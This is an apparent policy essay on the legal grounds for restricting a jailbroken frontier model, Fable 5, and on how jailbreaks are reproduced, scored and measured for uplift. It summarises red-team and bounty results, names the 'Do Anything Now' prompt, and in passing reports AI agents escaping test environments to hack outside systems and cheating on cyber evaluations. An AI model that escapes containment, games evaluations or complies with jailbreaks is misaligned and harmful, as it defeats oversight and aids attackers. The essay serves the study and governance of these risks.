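The weights are the easiest to treat as controlled technology, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable 5, so a control on weights would do nothing to stop a customer from jailbreaking it. The control would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that some of them might be the people best able to fix the problem.

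The government's legal position looks weakest on access, which is what the June letter restricted. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a user who sends a prompt sees only the reply and learns nothing about the weights, architecture or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) wrote in a rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing. Anthropic sells Fable 5 as a service, and the bureau also wrote that its regulations do not control services as such, with two exceptions. One covers work on missiles and on chemical and biological weapons, and the other covers servicing items involved in a violation.

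However, the passage on potential access does not settle the matter, because someone who has typed a question and read the answer has gone beyond that. One still has to ask what the exchange revealed. Commerce might also rely on the words "otherwise transferring", which the bureau kept in 2016 because it regards releases as only one kind of transfer. But some technology or source code still has to pass to the user, and it is not obvious what that would be.

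Commerce's most promising answer relies on distillation, which means training one model on another's replies to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. If enough replies can reproduce the model, Commerce could argue that giving access to it gradually releases it.

The Harvard Law Review essay replies with an analogy to object code, which the deemed-export rule leaves out even though engineers can sometimes, with much effort, reconstruct a program's source code from it. The analogy is helpful but imperfect, because distillation may be considerably more practical than such reconstruction. A better reply may be that distillation takes a very large number of queries. The risk of distillation could therefore justify controls on mass querying, but hardly on a Canadian engineer who asks Fable 5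 to debug a spreadsheet.

### Could the answers themselves be technology?

Rozenshtein's third possibility avoids the problem of release, since the model plainly gives its answers to the user. DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's agency for technology security, reproduces the regulatory definition of technology as information necessary for developing, producing, using or maintaining an item. If the regulations control software for breaking into computers, instructions for building or using it could count as technology. On this view, a model that gave those instructions to someone in Moscow would be exporting technology.

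The Harvard Law Review essay raises two objections. First, Lutnick's letter restricted the models by name and did not mention any category of answer or any controlled item that the answers would help to build. Second, answers do not exist until someone asks for them, so banning access to them in advance looks like banning potential access.

Both objections are convincing against the June letter but less so against the theory, because Commerce could write a better letter. It could name the controlled software, describe the kinds of answer that would help someone build it, and require a licence only for those answers. A jailbreak would then matter a great deal. Rozenshtein observes that a ban on all foreign access could be justified only as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters do not reliably stop the dangerous answers. A reproducible transcript of such an answer would be direct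 evidence that the filters are unreliable.

Officials would still have to check that the information was not already public. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, published information and software are outside the regulations. If a jailbroken model only repeats a public catalogue's description of a flaw, it has probably not exported anything the government can control. The government may be able to control new code that exploits the flaw. Amazon's researchers reportedly obtained both, so a finding based on this theory would have had to separate them.

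The same exclusion might protect the model itself. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic has a plausible argument that it had already made Fable 5 widely available. But to say that it published the software, Anthropic would have to treat public access as a way of distributing it. That is hard to reconcile with its strongest argument against the order, which is that users never receive the software. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, but a judge is unlikely to accept both arguments.

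### The Remote Access Security Act

The 2018 statute does not explicitly address remote access, according to the Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce regulate a foreign person's use of controlled American items over a network. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025, and the House of Representatives passed its version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *HR 2683 Passes in House*, 2026).

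The bill had not become law when Lutnick sent his letter. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) shows it still pending in the Senate in June 2026, with no action since 13 January. Rozenshtein treats the House vote as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use. His inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

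In November 2026 Commerce issued an interim rule on foreign data centres and remote access to computing power, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The rule covers who may use advanced chips, not who may query a model. When Lutnick lifted the June order, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports of the models, "including deemed export", as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He conceded nothing, so Commerce remains free to claim the same power again.

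If the bill passed, it would answer the question about access, but it would not tell officials how dangerous a jailbreak has to be.

### Other American powers

Commerce could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items. The Biden administration created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. The regulations also have a temporary classification, the 0Y521 series, for items whose final status officials have not yet decided. Either route would make clearer what the government was controlling, but neither would make a model's answer to a prompt an export.

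The President's sanctions powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act cover transactions as well as exports. The Treasury already uses them to stop Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But the President must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. A weakness in an American company's safeguards is not a foreign threat, so officials would have to identify the foreigners likely to exploit it. The Harvard Law Review essay considered using the emergency already declared in Executive Order 13873 over foreign threats to American communications technology, but found it a poor fit because that order was designed for imports.

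The sanctions statute also bars the President from regulating "informational materials" such as books and films. The provision Lutnick cited has a matching limit, because section 4817(b)(4) forbids the Secretary to control, under that subsection, any technology covered by the same exemption. The Harvard Law Review essay describes export regulations as lacking this limit, which may be true of the regulations in general but is not true of this provision. If a court decided that a model or its answers were informational materials, the June letter would lose half of its legal basis. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, made this argument about informational materials in a suit it filed on 23 June.

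### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, the President had issued an order setting up a different test, which does not depend on export law. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to decide the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA designates these models after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the government's cybersecurity agency.

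The order also called for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. It can also give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

A jailbreak probably doesn't affect whether the order covers a model, because the order refers to the model's capabilities, not the strength of its safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so they would presumably be treated the same way. The designation is also limited to cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

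The order states no legal consequence for being covered. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security's analysis of the order argues that the President could not have created such a requirement without a statute anyway, and that the courts would quickly have blocked any attempt.

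The administration finished the framework by early August but did not publish it. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). More than two months later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect UK AISI, which depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

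Critics on both sides of American politics say the scheme is licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto involuntary licensing regime, citing the order against Fable 5 and the limited release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only".

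Their argument depends on what happens to a developer that declines a government request. The executive order has no penalty for refusing, but Commerce has shown that it can send an is-informed letter three days after a launch. A developer that knows this may treat a request as an instruction. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, which Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) also attributes to government pressure, fits this explanation.

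Two cases are not much evidence of a settled system, and Anthropic's other disputes with the government complicated its case. But if the critics are right, developers have the burdens of a licensing system without its main benefit, which is knowing the standard in advance. The day after the June letter, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly complained that the decision did not follow from any formal test or agreed threshold.

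The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Thirty days may be very little time, even for a capable team, to test safeguards as well as abilities.

### The European Union's powers

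The European Union's law for general-purpose AI models, the AI Act, sets out a sequence of steps before a restriction. The Commission supervises these models through its AI Office. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

The process can start under Article 90, which lets a scientific panel of independent experts alert the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses "a concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The panel must give the relevant facts and its reasons. Article 91 then lets the Commission demand documents and information from the developer. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code. It may do this to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the developer's information is insufficient.

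The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models and can spread at scale. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to, for example, public health, safety or security. A jailbreak that anyone can copy could fit this definition if it enabled serious cyberattacks, but not if it produced only a few known software flaws.

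Article 93 contains the restrictions. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may ask a developer to:

- comply with its ordinary duties under the Act;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The article requires a "serious and substantiated concern", arising from a formal evaluation, before the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk. It does not repeat that condition for withdrawal or recall, which are far more drastic. Read literally, it lets the Commission recall a model on any ground that makes recall necessary and appropriate. That reading seems unlikely to survive in practice, because EU law also requires measures to be proportionate. It would be strange if the Commission needed a formal evaluation to ask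 for a better classifier but not to remove the whole product. It is safer to treat the stricter test as the minimum for withdrawal and recall too.

The Act also allows a more formal version of the bargain that ended the June dispute. Before asking for a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A developer that ignores a measure under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

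The first major use of these powers may involve AI agents that escaped their test environments, rather than a jailbreak. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, in a story that Reuters summarised, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked the two companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

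Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's powers. That argument would be much weaker for a jailbreak of a model like Fable 5, which the developer had already released to the public.

### Precaution without proof of harm

*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), which the Court of First Instance decided in September 2002, is the leading EU case on how much evidence an authority needs before it acts against an uncertain danger. The Council had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people, making related medicines less effective. Pfizer argued that nobody had shown this was happening.

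The court upheld the ban. It held that authorities need not wait until a risk is fully proven or harm has occurred, but cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk based on scientifically unverified conjecture. The scientific data available at the time of the decision must adequately support the risk, even if important uncertainties remain. The court also considered a zero-risk standard inappropriate, since nobody can prove that an additive will never do harm.

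This reasoning applies fairly well to jailbreaks, although the case was about animal feed and judges would have to adapt it to AI. "Someone may one day find a universal jailbreak" is true of every model and is close to the kind of conjecture the court rejected. If independent testers have reproduced a bypass, and it produces working attack code that other models cannot write, that is evidence of a real risk even if no criminal has used it. An unverified telephone report would probably not be enough, at least for a lasting ban, but it would be a good reason to start an evaluation under Article 92.

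In *Pfizer*, the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had not found enough evidence to support a ban on virginiamycin. The court allowed the Council to depart from that opinion, provided it gave reasons of a comparable scientific level. The Commission would presumably have to do the same if it wanted to recall a model after its own evaluators had found the safeguards strong. The two provisions that Lutnick cited contain no such duty.

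### Proposals for a written standard

Amodei's June proposal, as quoted by Rozenshtein, would let the government block a frontier model found, "in light of third-party assessment, to present unacceptable risks". Amodei also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The outside assessment is an important addition because it would give the developer and the public something to examine. But "unacceptable risks" is almost the same phrase as in section 744.22 and is no clearer here. The assessors would still need to know what result counts as unacceptable.

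In his more detailed November essay, Amodei outlined a law for frontier developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. He also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Most of these proposals concern the development of new models, so they would help only indirectly with a jailbreak found after release.

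Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means companies shaping regulation to serve their own interests, often by making it too expensive for smaller rivals to compete. The concern is legitimate because Anthropic can afford resident evaluators and months of testing more easily than a start-up can, and it would strongly influence rules based on its own practices. However, Sacks had defended the June order, so he does not object in principle to the government blocking a model. Officials can also use a power with no published standard to favour one company over another. Legislators could reduce the risk of capture by having an independent body set the tests and by exempting developers whose models fall well below the level of concern.

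The bills that the Congressional Research Service mentioned in July do not seem to set a test result at which the government could block a model, at least as its briefing describes them. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set out frameworks for transparency, assessment and security testing.

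Anyone drafting such a threshold has to decide whether a dangerous capability is enough to justify a restriction. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts two approaches. Under the first, the government restricts a model only if it materially adds to what an adversary could already do. Under the second, a sensitive capability is enough, even if other models have it too. The second is easier to administer because officials can test one model without tracking every alternative. It also lets them act before a capability spreads and can no longer be taken back. But it could cover nearly every advanced model, and restricting one of several equally capable models mostly moves users to the others.

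A statute could use each approach for a different purpose. If a model scored high on a capability test, its developer would have to give officials access to the model and its safeguards, a relatively small burden if the officials' concern proved unfounded. To block or recall the model, officials would also have to show that it gave attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere. Hoefer notes that CAISI already evaluates frontier models under agreements with the major developers, including with safeguards removed. He thinks the government lacks a published rule specifying which findings lead to which restrictions.

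## Reproducing the jailbreak and grading its severity

Whichever legal power a government uses, it will usually first hear of a jailbreak from someone who has a prompt, the model's reply and an opinion about its severity. Officials then have to find out how reliably the bypass works, what it works on and who could use it. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process for taking in reports, reproducing each attack and variants of it, trying it on other developers' models and rating its severity.

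### What a tester needs to establish

A jailbreak report is of little use unless it identifies the exact model and the safeguards in force at the time. Developers change safeguards often, sometimes without renaming the product. Fable 5 had different classifiers on 12 June and 1 July, so a tester who tried Amazon's technique in July would probably have concluded, wrongly, that it had never worked.

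An alarming reply attributed to Fable 5 may have come from Opus 4.8, the weaker model that usually answers when Fable 5's classifiers flag a request. Anthropic notifies users when this happens, but someone who copies the reply can leave out the notice. This is one reason to be careful with public claims like the one in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

A single transcript can mislead even if it is genuine. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model tries to build exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions, but only after an average of 27 turns. The first ten turns of a typical session would therefore seem to show Fable 5 helping freely with an exploit. A transcript of one of the three unflagged sessions would show a real failure, but one that happened in less than 1%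 of sessions.

Testers need to repeat the attempt many times and report the failures as well as the successes. Even a low success rate can matter, because attackers can also repeat their attempts. If a prompt works 1% of the time and each try is independent, someone who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that monitors its traffic might ban the account before then.

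Testers should also choose their tasks before they start, or they may report only the ones that worked. For its own tests, Anthropic picked cyber tasks that its older models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete. If a tester could not get Fable 5 to do one of these, the likely reason was its safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

Someone then has to check that the output works, ideally by running it in a closed environment. An automatic grader may not be enough. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers should check how the model reached its result as well as whether it passed.

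The report should also record how many hours the work took, how skilled the testers were and what tools they had. Someone with no stake in the outcome should be able to reproduce the result with the same prompt and configuration. No independent reproduction of Amazon's finding seems to be public.

### What red-teamers have found

The table lists the main tests of recent American safeguards. The January figures come from CNAS, the GPT-5.5 result from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), and the rest from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

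| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's paid testers, January 2026 | Classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Over 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, some narrow ones |
| UK AISI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Six hours of expert work | A universal jailbreak for cyber requests |
| Public bounty, up to 5 June 2026 | Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks |
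| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | Five days adapting one technique, about five on another | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, but nothing universal |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | None |
| UK AISI, June 2026 | Fable 5 with its final launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer tasks |

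The public bounty is weaker evidence about Fable 5 than press reports suggested, because participants were attacking Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had given the same classifier and a similar but not identical detector. Unlike real attackers, participants also could not run highly automated attacks, because they had no direct programming access, and could not rewind a conversation after a block.

Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind and had up to 400 turns per task. It completed 73% of a set of short cyber tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, but only 5% against Fable 5. This is good evidence that the new safeguards were much stronger than the old ones. Anthropic does not consider the remaining 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had defensive uses. That may be right, but outsiders would need to know which tasks the attacker completed to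 check it.

The private bounty did target Fable 5. If 2,000 independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below about 0.15%. That limit doesn't apply to a more skilled team, which would make different kinds of attempts. An outside partner that Anthropic does not name tried 30 public jailbreaks on the launch version, and Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn requests. UK AISI attacked the same version and had its own working jailbreak within hours. The partner's result is useful evidence about casual misuse but weak evidence about what specialists can do.

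The table does not show whether Fable 5 was easier or harder to break than GPT-5.5. In its statement on Fable 5, UK AISI warned that the hours it reported were not a measure of relative robustness, because the testing window was short and the team had to adapt its methods to long tasks. UK AISI has, however, reported a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

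The GPT-5.5 jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check the final fix because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that its launch safeguards blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other outside testing.

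GPT-5.5 therefore went on sale with a fix that UK AISI could not verify, and Commerce did not restrict the model. Seven weeks later, Commerce restricted Fable 5 over what Anthropic called a narrow jailbreak. Officials could defend treating the models differently by pointing to their abilities, as one did when he told Axios that Anthropic's competitors had not surpassed the level set by Mythos. But if that was the reason, the finding against Fable 5 depended mostly on the underlying model, and officials needed to show that the jailbreak gave access to that model's special abilities.

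### Had anyone found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5?

On 30 June Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. That claim is in some tension with UK AISI's progress, which Anthropic had published three weeks earlier.

According to UK AISI's statement in the system card, its first jailbreak got answers to single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. With about two more days of work, the team extended it to tasks in which the model acts over many turns. The extended jailbreak sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. The team was still modifying the attack when Fable 5 launched.

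Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously". Its test tasks ranged from a few tool calls to extended work, so a technique that gets answers but rarely finishes a job would not qualify. For example, if a bypass worked nine times out of ten at each step and the attacker could not retry, it would get through a 20-step task only about 12% of the time.

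CNAS would describe the same result differently, because it separates how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on from how long a task it can sustain. UK AISI's technique may have worked on a fairly wide range of requests but only for short tasks. UK AISI did not say whether it considered the technique universal.

Anthropic's statement is defensible, but an official who read only that statement would not learn that a government team had obtained answers about exploitation within hours. Anthropic had expected its safeguards to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts. In that test, they did so for complete long tasks but not for single questions. UK AISI does not seem to have published a final result.

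CAISI's work on Fable 5 is harder to assess. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article for security professionals, *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, says CAISI independently verified that the repaired classifier blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time. Anthropic's post reports only CAISI's general view that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. It gives no hours, tasks or success rates, so outsiders can't compare that judgement with UK AISI's.

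Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of the later Fable 5.1. If "critical" is meant as on Anthropic's own severity scale, where it is the top level, this statement does not rule out a jailbreak one level below.

### CAISI's published findings on Chinese models

The US government had already published a finding that relied partly on jailbreak rates. In September 2025, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, released *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents based on the same model were also 12 times more likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The agency concluded that the models' security shortcomings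 might pose a risk to developers, consumers and national security. Lutnick, who signed the Fable 5 letters nine months later, said the report showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

The gap between 94% and 8% is too wide to be chance and shows that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's answers would have helped an attacker. CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20% more cyber and software engineering tasks than the best DeepSeek model. A less capable model that complies readily may well be less dangerous than a more capable one that seldom complies. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models on its own machines, so the results don't reflect any extra filters on DeepSeek's own service.

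CAISI used a more careful method in July 2026 to test an open-weight model from another Chinese company (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Testers wrote 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose. They tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and kept the one that worked best. They then measured how often each model complied and how much relevant detail its answers contained.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with or without a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks the testers gave it, which involve building exploits but aren't framed as openly criminal. An official could accurately quote the first result to show that GLM-5.2 is fairly safe, or the second to show that it has hardly any cyber safeguards, so officials have to state in any finding what kinds of task the testers used.

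CAISI also states which safeguards were on. It turned off external safeguards, such as classifiers, when measuring the American models' abilities, then tested robustness on the versions the public gets. It warns that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether. A jailbreak rate for such a model is only a lower bound on how easily people can misuse it, and officials learn more from testing what the model can do.

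Testing without jailbreaks can be very misleading. *Security Stress Test*, an assessment on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every harmful request that testers made directly. With jailbreaks, low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. One public jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro unchanged.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

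Once testers know what a jailbreak does, officials need a way to compare it with others. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

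- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
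- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

Assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it if they think it understates the danger, for instance because the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they cannot lower it.

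If the capability gain is zero, however, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Without this rule, a jailbreak could get a high total while giving attackers nothing. For example, a prompt like "Do Anything Now" could be broad, easy to use and widely known even if the model it worked on offered no more help with hacking than a public textbook.

The rule makes the definition of capability gain extremely important. The draft definition is based on whether the output is useful to experts "and not only novices", but a jailbreak that let thousands of unskilled people do what a few hundred experts can already do might cause a lot of harm, especially through ransomware. The ease-of-weaponisation axis does not make up for this, because it measures skill with AI models, not skill at hacking. It would be better to score the gain for novices and experts separately and use the higher score.

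CNAS had proposed four axes on 26 June: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality is close to Anthropic's breadth, unlocks to capability gain, and diffusion to discoverability. Depth, which runs from a single reply to long autonomous tasks, has no direct equivalent on Anthropic's scale, although it changed most during UK AISI's work on Fable 5. The CNAS proposal has no axis for how much effort it takes to turn a jailbreak into an attack. It also has no numerical scores and no rule for stopping early, so it serves officials more as a checklist than as a way to grade severity.

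The choice of axes can greatly change how severe a jailbreak appears. A third system, described in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10, partly by how many models and vendors they affect. On that scale, a technique that gets the same dangerous answer from ten companies' models is worse than one that works on a single model. On Anthropic's scale, the gain is zero if the other models would give the answer without a jailbreak. 0DIN's score helps the industry decide which techniques to fix first, but a government that wants to restrict one model needs to know what that model adds to what others already provide.

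### Scoring Amazon's finding

Anthropic's and the government's descriptions of Amazon's jailbreak lead to very different scores on the draft scale. The table shows both scores, using Moussouris's account for details Anthropic didn't give.

| Axis | On Anthropic's description | On the government's description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration code | Above zero, and perhaps 4, because the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities |
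| Breadth | Low but above zero, because it worked on several vulnerabilities | Unknown, because officials published no list of tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | Fairly low, because the researchers needed several manual steps | Unknown |
| Discoverability | Zero, because Amazon reported it confidentially | Higher, if other companies found it too |
| Result | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0, with the level depending on the unknown scores |

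Capability gain, the first row, determines the result. Under Anthropic's description, scoring ends there and the other three rows make no difference. They do matter under the government's description, but officials have published almost nothing that could be used to score them. According to CNAS, the administration said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". That was a good reason to investigate quickly, but none of the axes measures the credibility of whoever reported the jailbreak.

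The zero for discoverability looks too low even if Anthropic is right about everything else. Amazon's researchers found the technique within two days of the launch, so others could presumably have found it as quickly. According to CNAS, officials received reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. If those researchers found the same technique independently, Amazon's decision to keep it confidential offered little protection. The scale should give confidentiality less weight when a technique is easy to rediscover.

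Anthropic's evidence of zero gain also does not show that the technique used in Amazon's exercise would fail on tasks only a Mythos-class model can do. It shows that weaker models could match what Fable 5 produced in the exercise, but the exercise used known flaws and flaws the researchers had planted, which may have been easy for any good model to find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to that class, but its post does not describe how it tested this.

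A tester could settle the question with a task on which the models' scores differ widely. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 with its safeguards off wrote a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. If Fable 5 scored near 88% with Amazon's technique, the bypass would have exposed the abilities that worried officials. If it scored near 9%, or the classifiers stopped it, Anthropic's description would be much more convincing. The test might take a capable team only a few days, and the government could publish the score without revealing the prompt.

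### Why the score changes over time

The score depends on the date, as Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows. In December 2021, a jailbreak that led a model to the flaw would have provided a large capability gain if nothing else could find it. If the jailbreak found only that flaw, its breadth would be 0, which would keep the total down. But under the draft, assessors could then raise the level because the flaw was new, hard to find, critical, and in widely used software.

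The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because the capability gain has fallen to zero.

A severity score needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison. If a government restricts a model because of a high score, it should have the jailbreak scored again whenever comparable models come out. A lower score would weaken the case for keeping the restriction, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. It would not mean that the original decision was wrong.

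### Who should do the scoring

One objection to the scale is that developers wrote it. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining the system that rates flaws in their own products. It would prefer that a neutral body maintain the scale, such as the Cloud Security Alliance, the Coalition for Secure AI or OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. Resilient Cyber's author favours OWASP's scoring project for AI vulnerabilities, of which he is a founding member.

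The objection has some force here, because Anthropic published the scale just after a dispute in which its rule about zero gain would have favoured the company. But CNAS had arrived at similar axes earlier, which suggests that they were not designed to suit one developer. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism. Assessors can also raise a provisional level but not lower it, so a developer cannot use its discretion to play down a bad result.

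That safeguard does not help much if the developer also decides that the capability gain is zero, because who does the scoring matters more than who wrote the scale. The two sides in the Amazon case disagreed about what the bypass had unlocked, so they could have agreed on the entire scale and still reached opposite results.

Government agencies have interests too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 because the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and rely on the government for money, but not on developers. Agencies would still make the final decision.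 The proposal is for cyber benchmarks, but it would work at least as well for jailbreaks, because a centre could rerun the prompt and report its scores to both the agency and the developer.

Even a fair severity score omits relevant facts, a lesson Resilient Cyber draws from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, US agencies used CVSS ratings to decide how quickly to fix flaws, although the ratings do not account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how exposed the affected system is. The government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced that approach with one based partly on such facts.

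Anthropic's four axes also do not measure whether criminals are already using a jailbreak, or what the jailbroken model is connected to. The same technique is far more dangerous against a model that can change a company's live systems than against a customer service chatbot. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that evaluators should disclose such limits instead of presenting a score as a full measure of real-world risk. An official who receives a CJS level should therefore also get the four separate scores, the test conditions and the reasons for any increase.

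## Measuring what the jailbreak adds to what attackers already have

Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly about uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the model than with the other tools available. Those other tools are the baseline. In its simplest form, uplift is a subtraction:

uplift = success rate with the jailbroken model − success rate with the baseline

Testers can also express uplift as a ratio, or as the time or money an attacker saves. A model that raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 4% quadruples that chance and adds three percentage points to it. The ratio sounds much worse, so officials should ask for both success rates.

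### A worked example

Suppose a government recruits 300 people with basic computing skills and randomly assigns them to three groups of 100. All three groups attempt the same hacking exercise, one with web search, one with a rival company's public model, and one with the jailbroken model.

| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Success with the jailbroken model | Uplift | 95% confidence interval |
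| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 17 to 43 points |
| Rival public model | 45% | 50% | 5 points | −9 to 19 points |

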